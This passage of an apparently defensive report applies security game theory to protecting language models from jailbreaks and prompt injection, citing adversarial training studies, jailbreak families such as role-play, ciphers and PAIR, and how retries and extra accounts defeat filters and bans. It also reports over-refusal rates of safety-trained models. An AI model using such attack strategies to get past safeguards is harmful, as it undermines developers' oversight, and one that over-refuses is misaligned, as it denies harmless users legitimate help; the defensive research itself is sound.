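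Reddi and colleagues compared their robots with ones trained without an adversary, on 15 control tasks. When a new adversary was trained to beat each finished robot, robots trained with the curriculum scored 4.2% higher than the comparison group, while robots that had faced a fully rational adversary from the start scored 5.7% lower. When there was no adversary but conditions such as mass and friction changed, the curriculum improved scores by 48.7% and training against a fully rational adversary improved them by 10.1%. Gradually increasing the adversary's strength instead of its rationality made performance in both tests worse than training with no adversary. In a separate test, a four-legged robot trained with the curriculum learned to anchor one leg against the wind while it crossed a maze.

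None of these experiments used a language model. Jailbreak training often has the opposite problem, because the attacker starts out weaker than the defender. Paulus and colleagues had to use a version of Llama without safety training as their attacker because the safety-trained version refused to write attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone, on single prompts and then on conversations, so that the defender does not dominate. A developer may therefore need to speed up the attacker's progress rather than slow it down.

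GPT-Red provides some evidence that practice against weaker attacks prepares a model for stronger ones. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of its attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on kinds of tasks they had left out of training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and the weak and strong ones came from the same attacker model. The result is therefore better evidence of resistance to stronger versions of familiar attacks than of resistance to an attacker with new ideas.

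### When the attacker model matters

Paulus and colleagues point out that, in theory, the best defender in AdvGame does not depend on the attacker. If the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, it should give the best reply to every prompt, however often the attacker sends it. Wen and colleagues rely on the same idea in MAGIC. Similarly, a police chief with enough guards to cover every terminal would not need a model of attackers.

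Real defenders face trade-offs between prompts, and the attacker model affects how they should make them. One comes from limited capacity. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to refuse one can change its replies to others. A developer who can't get every reply right has to decide which mistakes matter most, and that depends partly on which prompts attackers will send.

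Training data is limited too. AdvGame uses 32 requests per step for at most 1,000 steps and writes two prompts per request, or at most 64,000 prompts in total. If the attacker uses a kind of attack only once in 100,000 prompts, the defender will probably never see it.

One reason to train against a limited attacker is that a perfect one would send only its best prompts, so the defender would get no practice with the rest. A quantal attacker sometimes sends worse prompts, so the defender trains on more of what real people might try. The Llama defender's poor result on DAN prompts may come from this lack of practice, although Paulus and colleagues don't test that explanation.

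Over-refusal forces a trade-off even on a defender with unlimited capacity and data. The defender sees the prompt but not the intention behind it, so when harmful and harmless users write the same thing, the best reply depends on how many of each there are. Let $p$ be the share of all requests that are harmful, and let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the probabilities that an attacker and a harmless user write prompt $x$. The chance that the prompt is harmful is

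$$q(x) = \frac{p\,a(x)}{p\,a(x) + (1-p)\,b(x)}.$$

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that one harmless user in 1,000 asks a chemistry question framed as a scene from a thriller. If half of attackers use the same framing, 83% of these prompts are harmful, but if only 1% of attackers use it, 9% are harmful. MAGIC's rewards imply a refusal threshold of 25%, so the model should refuse these prompts in the first case and answer them in the second, even though the prompts are identical.

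A weak training attacker can also cause over-refusal. After AdvGame training, Llama answered only 69.9% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, while Qwen answered 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was not capable enough to write the difficult harmless prompts that would have taught the defender to tell such prompts from real jailbreaks. Whether the defender reasons privately before answering may also matter. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with Self-RedTeam, it answered 93.6% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts with private reasoning but only 52.8% without it.

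### A specification for two attack families

A safety team can write these choices down before training, as GPT-Red's team did for prompt injection. In GPT-Red, the attacker can change one tool's output or a few unimportant files, sees the user's latest message, and can test its attacks on the defender a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. Unlike most outsiders, the attacker can often see the probability the defender assigned to each word of its reply.

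Wallace and colleagues score a jailbreak by how close the model's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. They reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it, because the attacker learns nothing new.

The specification below is for a team that has to divide its effort between two families of attack, role-play and requests in rare languages. All the numbers are invented.

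| | Casual attacker | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mildly prohibited content (harm of 1) | Dangerous expertise (harm of 50) |
| Options | Role-play or a rare language | Role-play or a rare language |
| Information | Forum posts | The model's replies to test prompts |
| Budget | 1 attempt | 20 attempts, all in one family |
| Starting weights | 80% role-play, 20% rare language | 50% each |
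| λ | 5 | 20 |
| Share of attackers | 99% | 1% |

Suppose that, without any training, role-play attempts succeed 20% of the time and rare-language attempts 10%. If the team spends a share $e$ of its effort on role-play and the rest on rare languages, the success rates fall to

$$s_1 = 0.2\,(1-e), \qquad s_2 = 0.1\,e.$$

An attacker with $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability $S_i = 1-(1-s_i)^n$, if the attempts are independent. An attacker whose starting weight for family $i$ is $w_i$ then chooses it with probability

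$$q_i = \frac{w_i\,e^{\lambda S_i}}{w_1 e^{\lambda S_1} + w_2 e^{\lambda S_2}}.$$

The team adds up the expected harm from both types and looks for the value of $e$ that makes it smallest.

| Plan | Harm from 990 casual attackers | Harm from 10 determined attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on role-play | 29 | 439 | 468 |
| 69% on role-play (the best division) | 63 | 374 | 437 |
| 69% on role-play, and at most 5 attempts each | 63 | 145 | 208 |

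The best division of effort lowers the total by only 7%, because 20 attempts are usually enough to get through however the effort is divided. Limiting everyone to five attempts cuts it by more than half, but the limit would have to work even when people open new accounts. It would also help less if attackers learned from each failure. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could revise its prompts after seeing the defender's replies succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent attempts.

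The exact value of λ hardly matters in this example. If the determined attackers' λ were 5, the total under the 69% plan would be 434, and if they never made a mistake it would be 443. The plan makes the two families almost equally attractive to these attackers, so they gain nearly as much from the worse choice as from the better one. λ would matter more if one family led to much worse harm than the other.

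The share of determined attackers matters much more. If they were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the best plan would be to put all the effort into role-play, with a total harm of 73 against 101 for the 69% plan. A team with limited research time should estimate that share, and how many attempts each attacker can make, before refining λ. It should also add a column for harmless users, because novelists use role-play and many people write in rare languages, and the table does not include the harm of refusing them.

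## The case for limiting losses when the attacker model is wrong

A specification like that one is mostly guesswork, and a plan tuned to a guess can fail if attackers behave differently. Some security game researchers therefore stopped trying to predict attackers' mistakes and looked for ways to limit the harm those mistakes do to the defender. This matters most in games that are not zero-sum, where an attacker who makes a small error can do far more damage than one who makes none.

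### How MATCH limits the damage

Pita, John and colleagues introduced a method called MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012). It starts from the target $t^*$ that a perfectly rational attacker would choose. It then limits how much worse off the defender can be if the attacker chooses any other target $t$:

$$U_d(t^*) - U_d(t) \;\leq\; \beta\,\big[U_a(t^*) - U_a(t)\big].$$

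Here $U_d(t)$ and $U_a(t)$ are the defender's and the attacker's expected payoffs from an attack on $t$. The left side is the extra damage to the defender, and the bracket is the payoff the attacker loses by choosing $t$. With β = 1, a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 can lower the defender's by at most 0.1. Among the coverages that satisfy this limit for every target, the defender picks the one with the highest $U_d(t^*)$.

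MATCH gives the defender more protection against small attacker errors than against large ones, which makes sense if people make large errors less often. It does not predict how often attackers err.

The table applies MATCH to the two-target game in which a successful attack on the second target gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a loss of 3.

| β | Coverage of the first target | Loss if the attacker picks the first | Loss if the attacker picks the second | What the attacker gives up by picking the second |
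|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Very large | Just under 80% | 0.80 | 2.40 | Almost nothing |

Setting β to 0 gives the maximin strategy, and a very large β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender chooses a point between them by deciding how much expected utility to give up for protection against mistakes.

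The robust plan from Gan and colleagues instead has a guarantee that holds only if the attacker's error is no larger than the defender allowed for. The cause of the error does not matter, so the same plan works whether attackers misjudge the coverage or the defender has misjudged their payoffs.

MATCH changes nothing in the original two-target game. That game is zero-sum, so the defender gains whatever the attacker gives up by mistake, and MATCH's limit on the defender's losses always holds. *Monotonic Maximin* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) notes that the standard equilibrium, MATCH and the maximin strategy are the same in every zero-sum game.

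### MATCH against quantal response

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 363 online workers, who played 8,823 rounds of the familiar game with eight gates and three guards. Participants saw the coverage and payoffs at each gate and learned the result after each game. They received $1.50, plus or minus 15 cents per point on a sample of their games. The researchers left β at 1 and compared MATCH with a quantal response defense whose λ, about 0.75, came from earlier data.

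On four sets of payoffs from earlier research, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response on two, and the other two showed no significant difference. The two defenses were nearly the same in these games, so the researchers generated 1,000 more sets and picked 100 that ranged from games where the defenses barely differed to games where they differed greatly. MATCH did significantly better on 42 of these, quantal response on 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference.

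Poor prediction seems to explain part of this result. Quantal response failed a statistical test of fit on 83 of the 100 sets. But even on the 17 sets where it passed, its defense won only three times and lost twice.

The value of λ might have been wrong for these games, so Pita and colleagues refitted it separately for 15 sets of payoffs, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. With 41 new participants, MATCH still did significantly better than the refitted defense on eight sets, and there was no significant difference on the other seven. The researchers had chosen all 15 from games MATCH had already won, so we can't use this test to estimate how often MATCH would win in general, but it shows that refitting λ was not enough to reverse the result. The values also varied so widely that a λ fitted in one setting may not suit another.

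### The reply from the modelers

In *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) acknowledged that this result called into question the value of modeling attackers. They suspected that the weak part of quantal response was its use of expected payoffs. They tested this with SUQR, which replaces expected payoffs with a weighted sum of visible features.

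Nguyen and colleagues report the test in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. It involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The researchers chose 22 sets of payoffs on which the two defenses differed and had the same people attack both. The table shows how many sets each defense won by a statistically significant margin.

| Attackers | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
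|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, weights from 8-gate games | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were the 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit who had also played against the best-response plan. SUQR's advantage over MATCH was much weaker against them. It had the higher average on 11 of the 22 sets, compared with 16 against online workers, counting differences that were not statistically significant. The small sample makes significant differences harder to find, but it does not explain an even split. SUQR's weights had been fitted to online workers, and the researchers had too little access to experts to refit the weights and test again.

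In the larger game, new weights fitted to 388 choices raised the number of wins from 8 to 11. A developer with good data on its attackers can therefore expect more from a behavioral model than a developer that has to borrow weights, as the designers of a first jailbreak model would.

The researchers also improved MATCH by using SUQR's weighted sum to measure what the attacker gives up. The new version beat the old one on 11 sets and lost on 3. When they also chose β by simulating SUQR attackers, SUQR's lead over this version shrank to 5 wins against 3. Better knowledge of what attackers want therefore helped both methods.

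MATCH makes no assumption about how often attackers err, but the defender still needs to know an attacker's payoffs to calculate what the attacker gives up by erring. Nobody has measured those payoffs for jailbreakers.

### What a wrong model costs

In the zero-sum version of the two-target game, a defender who expects attackers with λ = 1 covers the first target 93% of the time. The table compares the average loss under this plan with the average losses under two safer plans.

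| Coverage of the first target | Attackers with λ = 1 | Attackers with λ = 4 | Best responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (maximin) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 83% (best for λ = 4) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 93% (best for λ = 1) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

If the attacker model is right, 93% coverage reduces the loss by 0.09 compared with the maximin strategy. If attackers best-respond instead, it increases the loss by 0.13. In a mix of the two types, 93% coverage therefore does better than maximin on average only if more than 58% of attackers fit the model. Small errors in λ matter little, since 93% coverage beats maximin as long as the true value is below about 2.1.

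Planning for a higher λ than the evidence suggests protects the defender with little sacrifice. A defender who plans for λ = 4 gives up about half the possible saving against attackers with λ = 1, but never does more than 0.03 worse than maximin. If fewer than 40% of attackers have λ = 1 and the rest best-respond, the best coverage is exactly 80%. As the share of λ = 1 attackers rises above 40%, the best coverage gradually increases.

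These percentages hold only if every attacker does the same damage. If a best responder's successes did ten times as much harm, the share of attackers who must fit the model for the 93% plan to be worthwhile would rise from 58% to 93%. A developer whose most careful attackers are also the most dangerous should require very strong evidence before relying on attackers to be careless.

Attackers can also make the model wrong on purpose. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) studies a skilled attacker who hides among careless ones while the defender is collecting data. Suppose the defender covers the first target 90% of the time and records 1,000 attacks by people with λ = 4, about 119 of them on the first target. If the skilled attacker adds 415 deliberately bad attacks on that target, its share of the recorded attacks rises to 38%, which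 is what λ = 1 predicts. The defender then covers the first target 93% of the time instead of 83%, which raises the value of a serious attack on the second target from 0.83 to 0.93.

Butler and colleagues show how to calculate the range of true λ values that could have produced the fitted one, given a limit on how many attacks are fake. The defender then plans for the worst value in that range. Developers who learn from chat logs may need a similar precaution, because failed jailbreak attempts take almost no effort to send.

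Jiang and colleagues go further and do without λ. They assume only that attackers are at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one, and look for the plan with the best guaranteed result against any such attacker. In one example with three targets and one guard, this plan guarantees the defender −3.65, compared with −4.38 for the maximin strategy. Computing it takes more than seven minutes with ten targets, but they also give faster approximations.

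They also measured how far other plans fall short of the payoffs their planners expect. In simulated games with 12 targets and six guards, a planner using quantal response would have expected an average payoff of 0.67 but received 0.05 against the worst attacker of this kind. A planner using the standard equilibrium would have expected 4.09 and received −0.05. These averages come from games in which the two sides' payoffs were uncorrelated, and the differences were smaller in games closer to zero-sum.

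### Why ties make the standard equilibrium look safer than it is

The standard equilibrium's forecasts are so optimistic partly because it usually leaves several targets tied and counts on the attacker to choose the one that suits the defender. Rahman and colleagues prove what happens if the attacker follows quantal response instead. Suppose that $k$ targets are tied, and let $D_1, \dots, D_k$ be the defender's expected payoffs from attacks on them, with $D_1$ the highest. As λ grows, the forecast exceeds the actual payoff by

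$$D_1 - \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \cdots + D_k}{k}.$$

The first term is the payoff from the tied target that the defender prefers, and the second is the average payoff over all tied targets. Even a nearly perfect attacker has no reason to prefer one tied target to another, so attacks spread evenly over them.

In the two-target game where the defender loses 3 on the second target, the equilibrium covers the first target 80% of the time, with a predicted loss of 0.8. Quantal attackers split evenly between the targets, so the average loss is 1.6, whatever their λ. With λ = 4, lowering coverage of the first target to 79% draws only 55% of attackers to it and reduces the loss only to 1.53. To draw 90% of them, the defender would have to lower coverage to 69%, and then even attacks on the first target would cause an average loss of 1.24. The overall loss is lowest, at 1.29, when coverage is about 72%.

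Rahman and colleagues studied this problem in simulated computer networks, where the defender places decoys that look like real machines and the attacker chooses a machine to attack. They took the vulnerabilities from public databases and tested networks of 8 and 16 machines using two versions of a standard severity score. The larger network contains duplicates that tie exactly, such as three servers with the same flaw.

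### Quantal response as insurance

Rahman and colleagues recommend planning for a quantal attacker even when nobody knows the true λ. They compare this to insurance, because the defender accepts a slightly worse result against a perfect attacker in return for protection against imperfect ones.

The experiments paired six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, with the same six true values in each of the four games, for 144 combinations in total. The quantal plan beat the standard equilibrium in all of them. In the 16-machine network under the newer score, the improvement ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19. The defender loses about 77 points in that game, so the average improvement is about a quarter of one percent. The two plans put decoys on the same machines in nearly the same proportions.

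Rahman and colleagues' headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test. They varied five features of the game, such as the reward for catching an attacker, over five values each, and compared average results in each of the 25 configurations. The quantal plan did better in all 25, but the researchers rescaled the payoffs in each configuration, so these percentages can't be compared with the point differences in the main test. Percentages are also a poor way to compare payoffs, because adding the same constant to every payoff changes the percentages without changing anyone's best strategy. The consistency of the wins is better evidence than the size of the gains, and the researchers call the absolute margins modest.

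In the test most useful to a developer, Rahman and colleagues ran one fixed plan, designed for λ = 2, against 18 attackers, only some of whom followed quantal response. The plan did better than the standard equilibrium against 12 of them, about the same against two and worse against four. Those four always or often chose the target that the equilibrium predicts, and the plan's losses against them were 0.12 to 0.24 points. Its largest gain was 1.08 points, against an attacker who accepted any nearly optimal target and picked the one that hurt the defender most. These results support the comparison with insurance, since the largest gain was several times the largest loss.

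All of these attackers were computer programs. The comparison was also against a perfect-rationality plan and two simple ones, not MATCH, so it does not show which kind of protection is better.

In the 8-machine network, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage. The defender's best achievable payoff was −47.3 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1), −51.2 against a moderately confused one (λ = 0.5), and −48.9 against a perfect one. The two-target game with the high-loss second target has the same pattern. The lowest average loss the defender can achieve is 1.5 against attackers who choose at random, 1.6 when λ is 0.25, and close to 0.8 against perfect attackers.

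This is probably because the defender can steer a perfect attacker towards a less harmful target by making it slightly more attractive. A confused attacker ignores such small differences but still avoids heavily guarded targets more often than one who chooses at random.

### Near-ties among jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks are variants of one another, so they often work about equally well. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested three strategies for PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising the prompt it sends to another. Against the open model Mistral-7B, role-play succeeded on 53% of harmful requests, logical argument on 55% and appeals to authority on 69%.

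Someone choosing among these would need nearly 10,000 attempts with each of the first two to reliably detect the difference between them, compared with about 185 each to distinguish 55% from 69%. Individual prompts are also unpredictable. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten replies to each jailbreak prompt, and the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

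Some attacks work much better than others, so an attacker's options are not always nearly tied. Maple and colleagues also tested bijection learning, which teaches a model a made-up code and then uses it to send the request. Across 36 settings on the same model, the best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%. In the defense paper *AlcaTRAz* (2026), several families of attack scored 9 or 10 on harmfulness against undefended models, while others had median scores of 4 or less. After the defense, one of the strongest families still had a median of 8, while a cipher attack fell from 9 to 2. Defenses can therefore break ties as well as create them. A team that always works on the most successful remaining attack will tend to create ties, much as a planner does by adding guards to the most attractive target.

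A tie between jailbreaks makes the developer's forecast too optimistic only if the tied attacks do different amounts of harm. Two wordings that extract the same recipe are equally harmful, so it doesn't matter which one people use. But suppose role-play and ciphers each get past the model 5% of the time. Reviewers, whose work attackers can't see, stop 80% of the role-play successes before they do harm but only 20% of the cipher successes. A developer who assumes that everyone uses role-play expects 1% of attempts to cause harm. The actual figure is 2.5% if attackers split evenly and 4% if they all use ciphers.

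If the developer could rearrange the reviewers to stop half of each kind of attack, the figure would be 2.5% whichever kind attackers preferred. When λ is high, the quantal plans in the decoy games similarly make the defender's loss about the same at each of the tied targets. A developer can apply this idea without estimating λ if it can estimate how much harm each kind of attack does.

This kind of protection is less useful against jailbreakers who can keep trying. In Maple and colleagues' test, the best of the three strategies worked on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three worked on 88%. If a jailbreaker is willing to try all three, the order doesn't affect whether they get through.

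## Whether the defender really moves first

In a security game, the defender commits to a strategy, and the attacker studies it and then strikes once. A jailbreaker who tries one strategy after another departs from this sequence. The maximin strategy, the behavioral models and the methods for limiting losses are all based on it, so a developer who borrows any of them should check how much of the sequence holds for a language model.

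### What commitment is worth

When both sides move at once, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. Korzhyk and colleagues explain why a leader who can commit never does worse than this, provided that the follower breaks ties in her favor. She can always commit to her equilibrium strategy, and the follower's best response will be at least as good for her as the equilibrium, or she can commit to a better strategy if she has one.

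In many security games, commitment doesn't change how the defender should allocate coverage. In the two-target game where the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 3 from a successful attack on the second target, the strong Stackelberg and Nash equilibria both cover the first target 80% of the time. But in the Nash equilibrium the attacker chooses the second target four times out of seven, and the defender loses 1.71 on average, compared with 0.8 in the Stackelberg equilibrium. Commitment helps here only by steering the attacker to the first target. The defender can do this by covering that target slightly less than 80% of the time, but an attacker who can't see the coverage can't respond to the change.

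Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if the attacker picks a single target and a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of it. Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet the second condition, but air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could ride one leg as an ordinary passenger, but that would meet the condition only if attackers believed the marshal wouldn't step in.

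| Type of game | Stackelberg and Nash strategies | Maximin strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The same | The same as both |
| Not zero-sum, and both conditions hold | Every Stackelberg strategy is a Nash strategy | Can differ from both |
| Not zero-sum, and the attacker hits several targets | Often differ | Can differ from both |

When the Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues tested many settings, generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each. When the attacker could hit only one target and only the second condition failed, fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy. This mismatch was much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets.

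One of their examples shows how much a defender can gain when such an attacker can see the coverage. One guard protects three targets, and the attacker hits two. The defender loses 11 points if the first target is hit while unguarded and 10 if it is hit while guarded. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the attacker can see the coverage, the guard should stand at the first target two thirds of the time. The attacker then hits the other two, and the defender loses 5 points on average. If the attacker can't see the coverage, guarding the first target saves only one point and doesn't deter the attacker. The guard then never stands there, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 points on average.

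Jailbreakers can try many methods, so they resemble an attacker who can attack several targets more than one who picks a single target. A developer's protection of the most dangerous material can discourage people from trying to jailbreak the model only if they can see that protection.

### How much attackers see

Watching an airport takes time, and the police may notice. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who observes checkpoints for 20 days and strikes about a week later. If a checkpoint is there 80% of the time, the attacker typically sees it on 14 to 18 of those days, and so can't tell 70% coverage from 90%.

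A defender can exploit an attacker who makes only a few observations, and sometimes does better when the attacker makes one more. In one example, a guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99. With the best plan for each case, the defender loses 0.497 to an attacker who observes once but only 0.469 to one who observes twice. The two observations often cancel out, and the attacker then chooses the slightly more valuable target, where the defender has placed extra coverage.

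That plan covers the first target about 61% of the time. If the attacker knows the coverage, the defender loses 0.60, compared with 0.50 under the standard plan, whatever the attacker has seen. The defender would risk an extra 0.10 to gain 0.03. An, Kempe and colleagues warn that a plan tuned to an exact number of observations could backfire badly if that number is slightly wrong.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that defenders in zero-sum games can usually ignore the problem. They compare a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker with one who knows exactly how many observations, $k$, the attacker will make. If there are $m$ guards and each can protect up to $d$ targets at once, the first defender's disadvantage is at most on the order of

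$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk)}{k}}.$$

With one guard, one target attacked at a time and payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof limits the disadvantage to about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The result doesn't hold outside zero-sum games, where the disadvantage can be close to 0.5 even after many observations.

Jailbreakers can easily make thousands of observations. Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times will usually learn the model's refusal rate for it to within two or three percentage points. Full information is therefore a reasonable assumption for prompts that people have thought of, but it is too pessimistic for the rest, because sampling reveals nothing about an attack that nobody has tried.

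Nasr and colleagues provide evidence that attackers use what they see. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed test set succeeded against two prompt injection defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but more than 95% succeeded when a search adapted to each defense. A fixed test set reverses the order of the game, because its attackers chose their prompts before the defense existed. A low attack success rate on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a defense will withstand attackers who can study it.

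### What a developer commits to

Parts of a developer's defense differ in how visible and how permanent they are.

| Part of the defense | What a jailbreaker can learn | Whether the developer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights that anyone can download | Everything | No, because people keep their copies |
| A model on the developer's own servers | Its reply to any prompt they send | Yes, without notice |
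| Filters | Whether a prompt got through, but often not what blocked it | Yes |
| Human review and account bans | Little until they lose an account | Yes |
| Later updates | Nothing until release | They are the change |

Only the weights are a full commitment. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) makes the same objection about physical security, where the Stackelberg model fits only if attackers watch the defender and can see what the defender has been doing. They can't see plainclothes police, for example.

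In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) analyzes games in which followers can see only some of the leader's choices. Each cell of this example gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

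Without commitment, the leader plays a, which is best for her whatever the follower does. The follower responds with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, she plays a and b with equal probability, the follower plays A, and she gets 6.5.

Now suppose that outsiders can't tell a from b, or c from d. Nobody will believe that she plays b, since a looks the same and gives her a higher payoff. She can still build a reputation for choosing c or d half the time. Her best plan is to split her play between a and d, which gives her a payoff of 3.5.

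A developer who promises to read flagged conversations carefully faces the leader's problem of making a commitment believable. Skimming them takes less work and looks the same from outside, so the promise alone will deter few people. An outside audit, or published figures on bans, would let outsiders see that the developer reads carefully.

Designers of jailbreak games disagree about who leads, partly because they describe different moments. Han and Zhu have the defender lead each round, after an opening prompt from the attacker. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues have the attacker write a prompt first and the defender reply. They describe earlier self-play methods such as Self-RedTeam as symmetric games with no leader. In practice, a developer fixes how the model will reply, a jailbreaker then writes a prompt, and the model replies.

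In a zero-sum game, a developer gains nothing by fixing replies in advance rather than choosing the best reply to each prompt, because the best reply for the defender is also the worst for the attacker. In other games, committing in advance can help. For example, a company might prefer to keep a paying customer whose attack has failed, but a known policy of banning attackers could have discouraged the attempt.

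### When a failed attack costs nothing

A jailbreaker who meets a refusal can send another prompt a few seconds later, whereas a terrorist caught at a checkpoint usually can't try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

Retries also undo the benefit of randomizing, which depends on keeping the current draw hidden. According to *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), the security systems then in use all assumed that attackers couldn't see even part of that day's deployment. A jailbreaker can keep trying until a draw suits them, without needing to see it.

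In the original two-target game, covering the first target 80% of the time limits the average loss from a single attack to 0.8, compared with 1 for a guard who never moves. Suppose the attacker can keep trying one target until an attack succeeds, with the guard's position drawn again before each try. With ten tries at the first target, the attacker succeeds 89% of the time and the defender loses 3.6 on average. Under the best plan against ten tries, the defender covers the first target 97% of the time and loses almost exactly 1 on average, so randomizing has almost no advantage over never moving.

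A developer who wants to randomize, for instance by using several versions of a filter, should therefore assign each account one version and keep it there. If the system picks a version for each prompt, a jailbreaker can resend the same text until one version lets it through. The drawback of fixed assignments is that a prompt that beats an account's version keeps working until the developer notices.

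Real attempts are rarely independent. If 100 attempts all use a trick that the model has learned to recognize, they may all fail. Lohn (2026) makes this point about computer worms in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. Every copy of a worm uses the same technique, so its attacks on any one target typically all succeed or all fail.

But attackers can also learn from failure, which is worse for the defender than independence. Suppose a system has two layers of defense, and an attempt beats each one 2% of the time. An attacker who has to beat both at once by luck needs 2,500 attempts on average. In Lohn's model of a learning attacker, a layer stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, so the average falls to about 100. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) likewise show that network defenses that don't account for attackers changing course mid-attack can do arbitrarily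 worse than defenses that do.

A jailbreaker can learn this way only if they can tell which layer stopped a prompt. Giving the same refusal message whether the filter or the model blocked the prompt would probably slow that learning.

### Making failure costly again

Defenders of computer networks can slow attackers with account lockouts and other delays, as Lohn notes, and a developer can do the same. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that the developer closes the account after a failed attempt with probability $d$. The chance that the jailbreaker succeeds before losing the account is

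$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

The table assumes independent attempts with a 1% chance of success.

| Rule | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts, no penalty | 63% |
| 10 attempts in total | 10% |
| 10 attempts per account, ten accounts | 63% |
| 5% chance of a ban after each failure, one account | 17% |
| The same ban, two accounts | 31% |
| The same ban, ten accounts | 84% |

A small risk of a ban strongly deters a jailbreaker who has only one account, but it does little to stop someone with ten. Limiting conversation length does even less on its own, because starting a new conversation is free. Identity checks help by making accounts expensive. If a new account costs $5, a jailbreaker facing the 5% ban risk should expect to spend about $30 before succeeding. If each account needs a different person's verified identity, the cost could be many times higher.

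Bans also affect harmless users. Anthropic reports that its newer filters wrongly refuse about 500 of every million harmless queries. At that rate, someone who sends 2,000 harmless prompts a year will get one wrongful refusal on average. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban, the developer would wrongly ban nearly 50,000 of every million such users each year. To justify a ban, it would need better evidence than a single refusal, such as a pattern of related attempts or a human reviewer's judgment.

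Lohn calculates how well detection works when many attackers learn from failure. With 15 layers of defense that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it only to about 9%.

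These figures are too optimistic for jailbreaking. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and that each detection lets the defender repair everything the attacker had broken. Jailbreakers do share, few developers have 15 separate layers, and retraining a model takes longer than resetting a password. None of these measures work on downloaded weights, since the developer can't see the attempts or close an account.

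### The developer as follower

A developer who patches a model after a new jailbreak appears is responding to the attacker. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic et al., 2021) argues that the order of play depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers study it and respond, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted.

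A developer can be either leader or follower, depending on which side can adapt faster. A jailbreaker can revise a prompt in seconds, far faster than anyone can update a model, so the developer leads against jailbreakers who are adjusting wording. A new family of attacks may take months to invent, while a filter update might take days, so the developer can follow in that case.

Following can be better than leading. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard prediction problem, both sides prefer that the people being classified lead. Their model suits a bank and its loan applicants, who share some interests. The result probably doesn't apply to a developer and someone seeking a nerve agent recipe, because they share almost none.

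Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, give a more relevant argument for letting the defender move second. Their defender starts out knowing none of the system's weaknesses and, after each attack, shifts some of its budget towards the routes the attacker used. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return per unit of cost gets as close as the defender likes to what it would be under the best fixed plan made with advance knowledge of every weakness, or falls below it.

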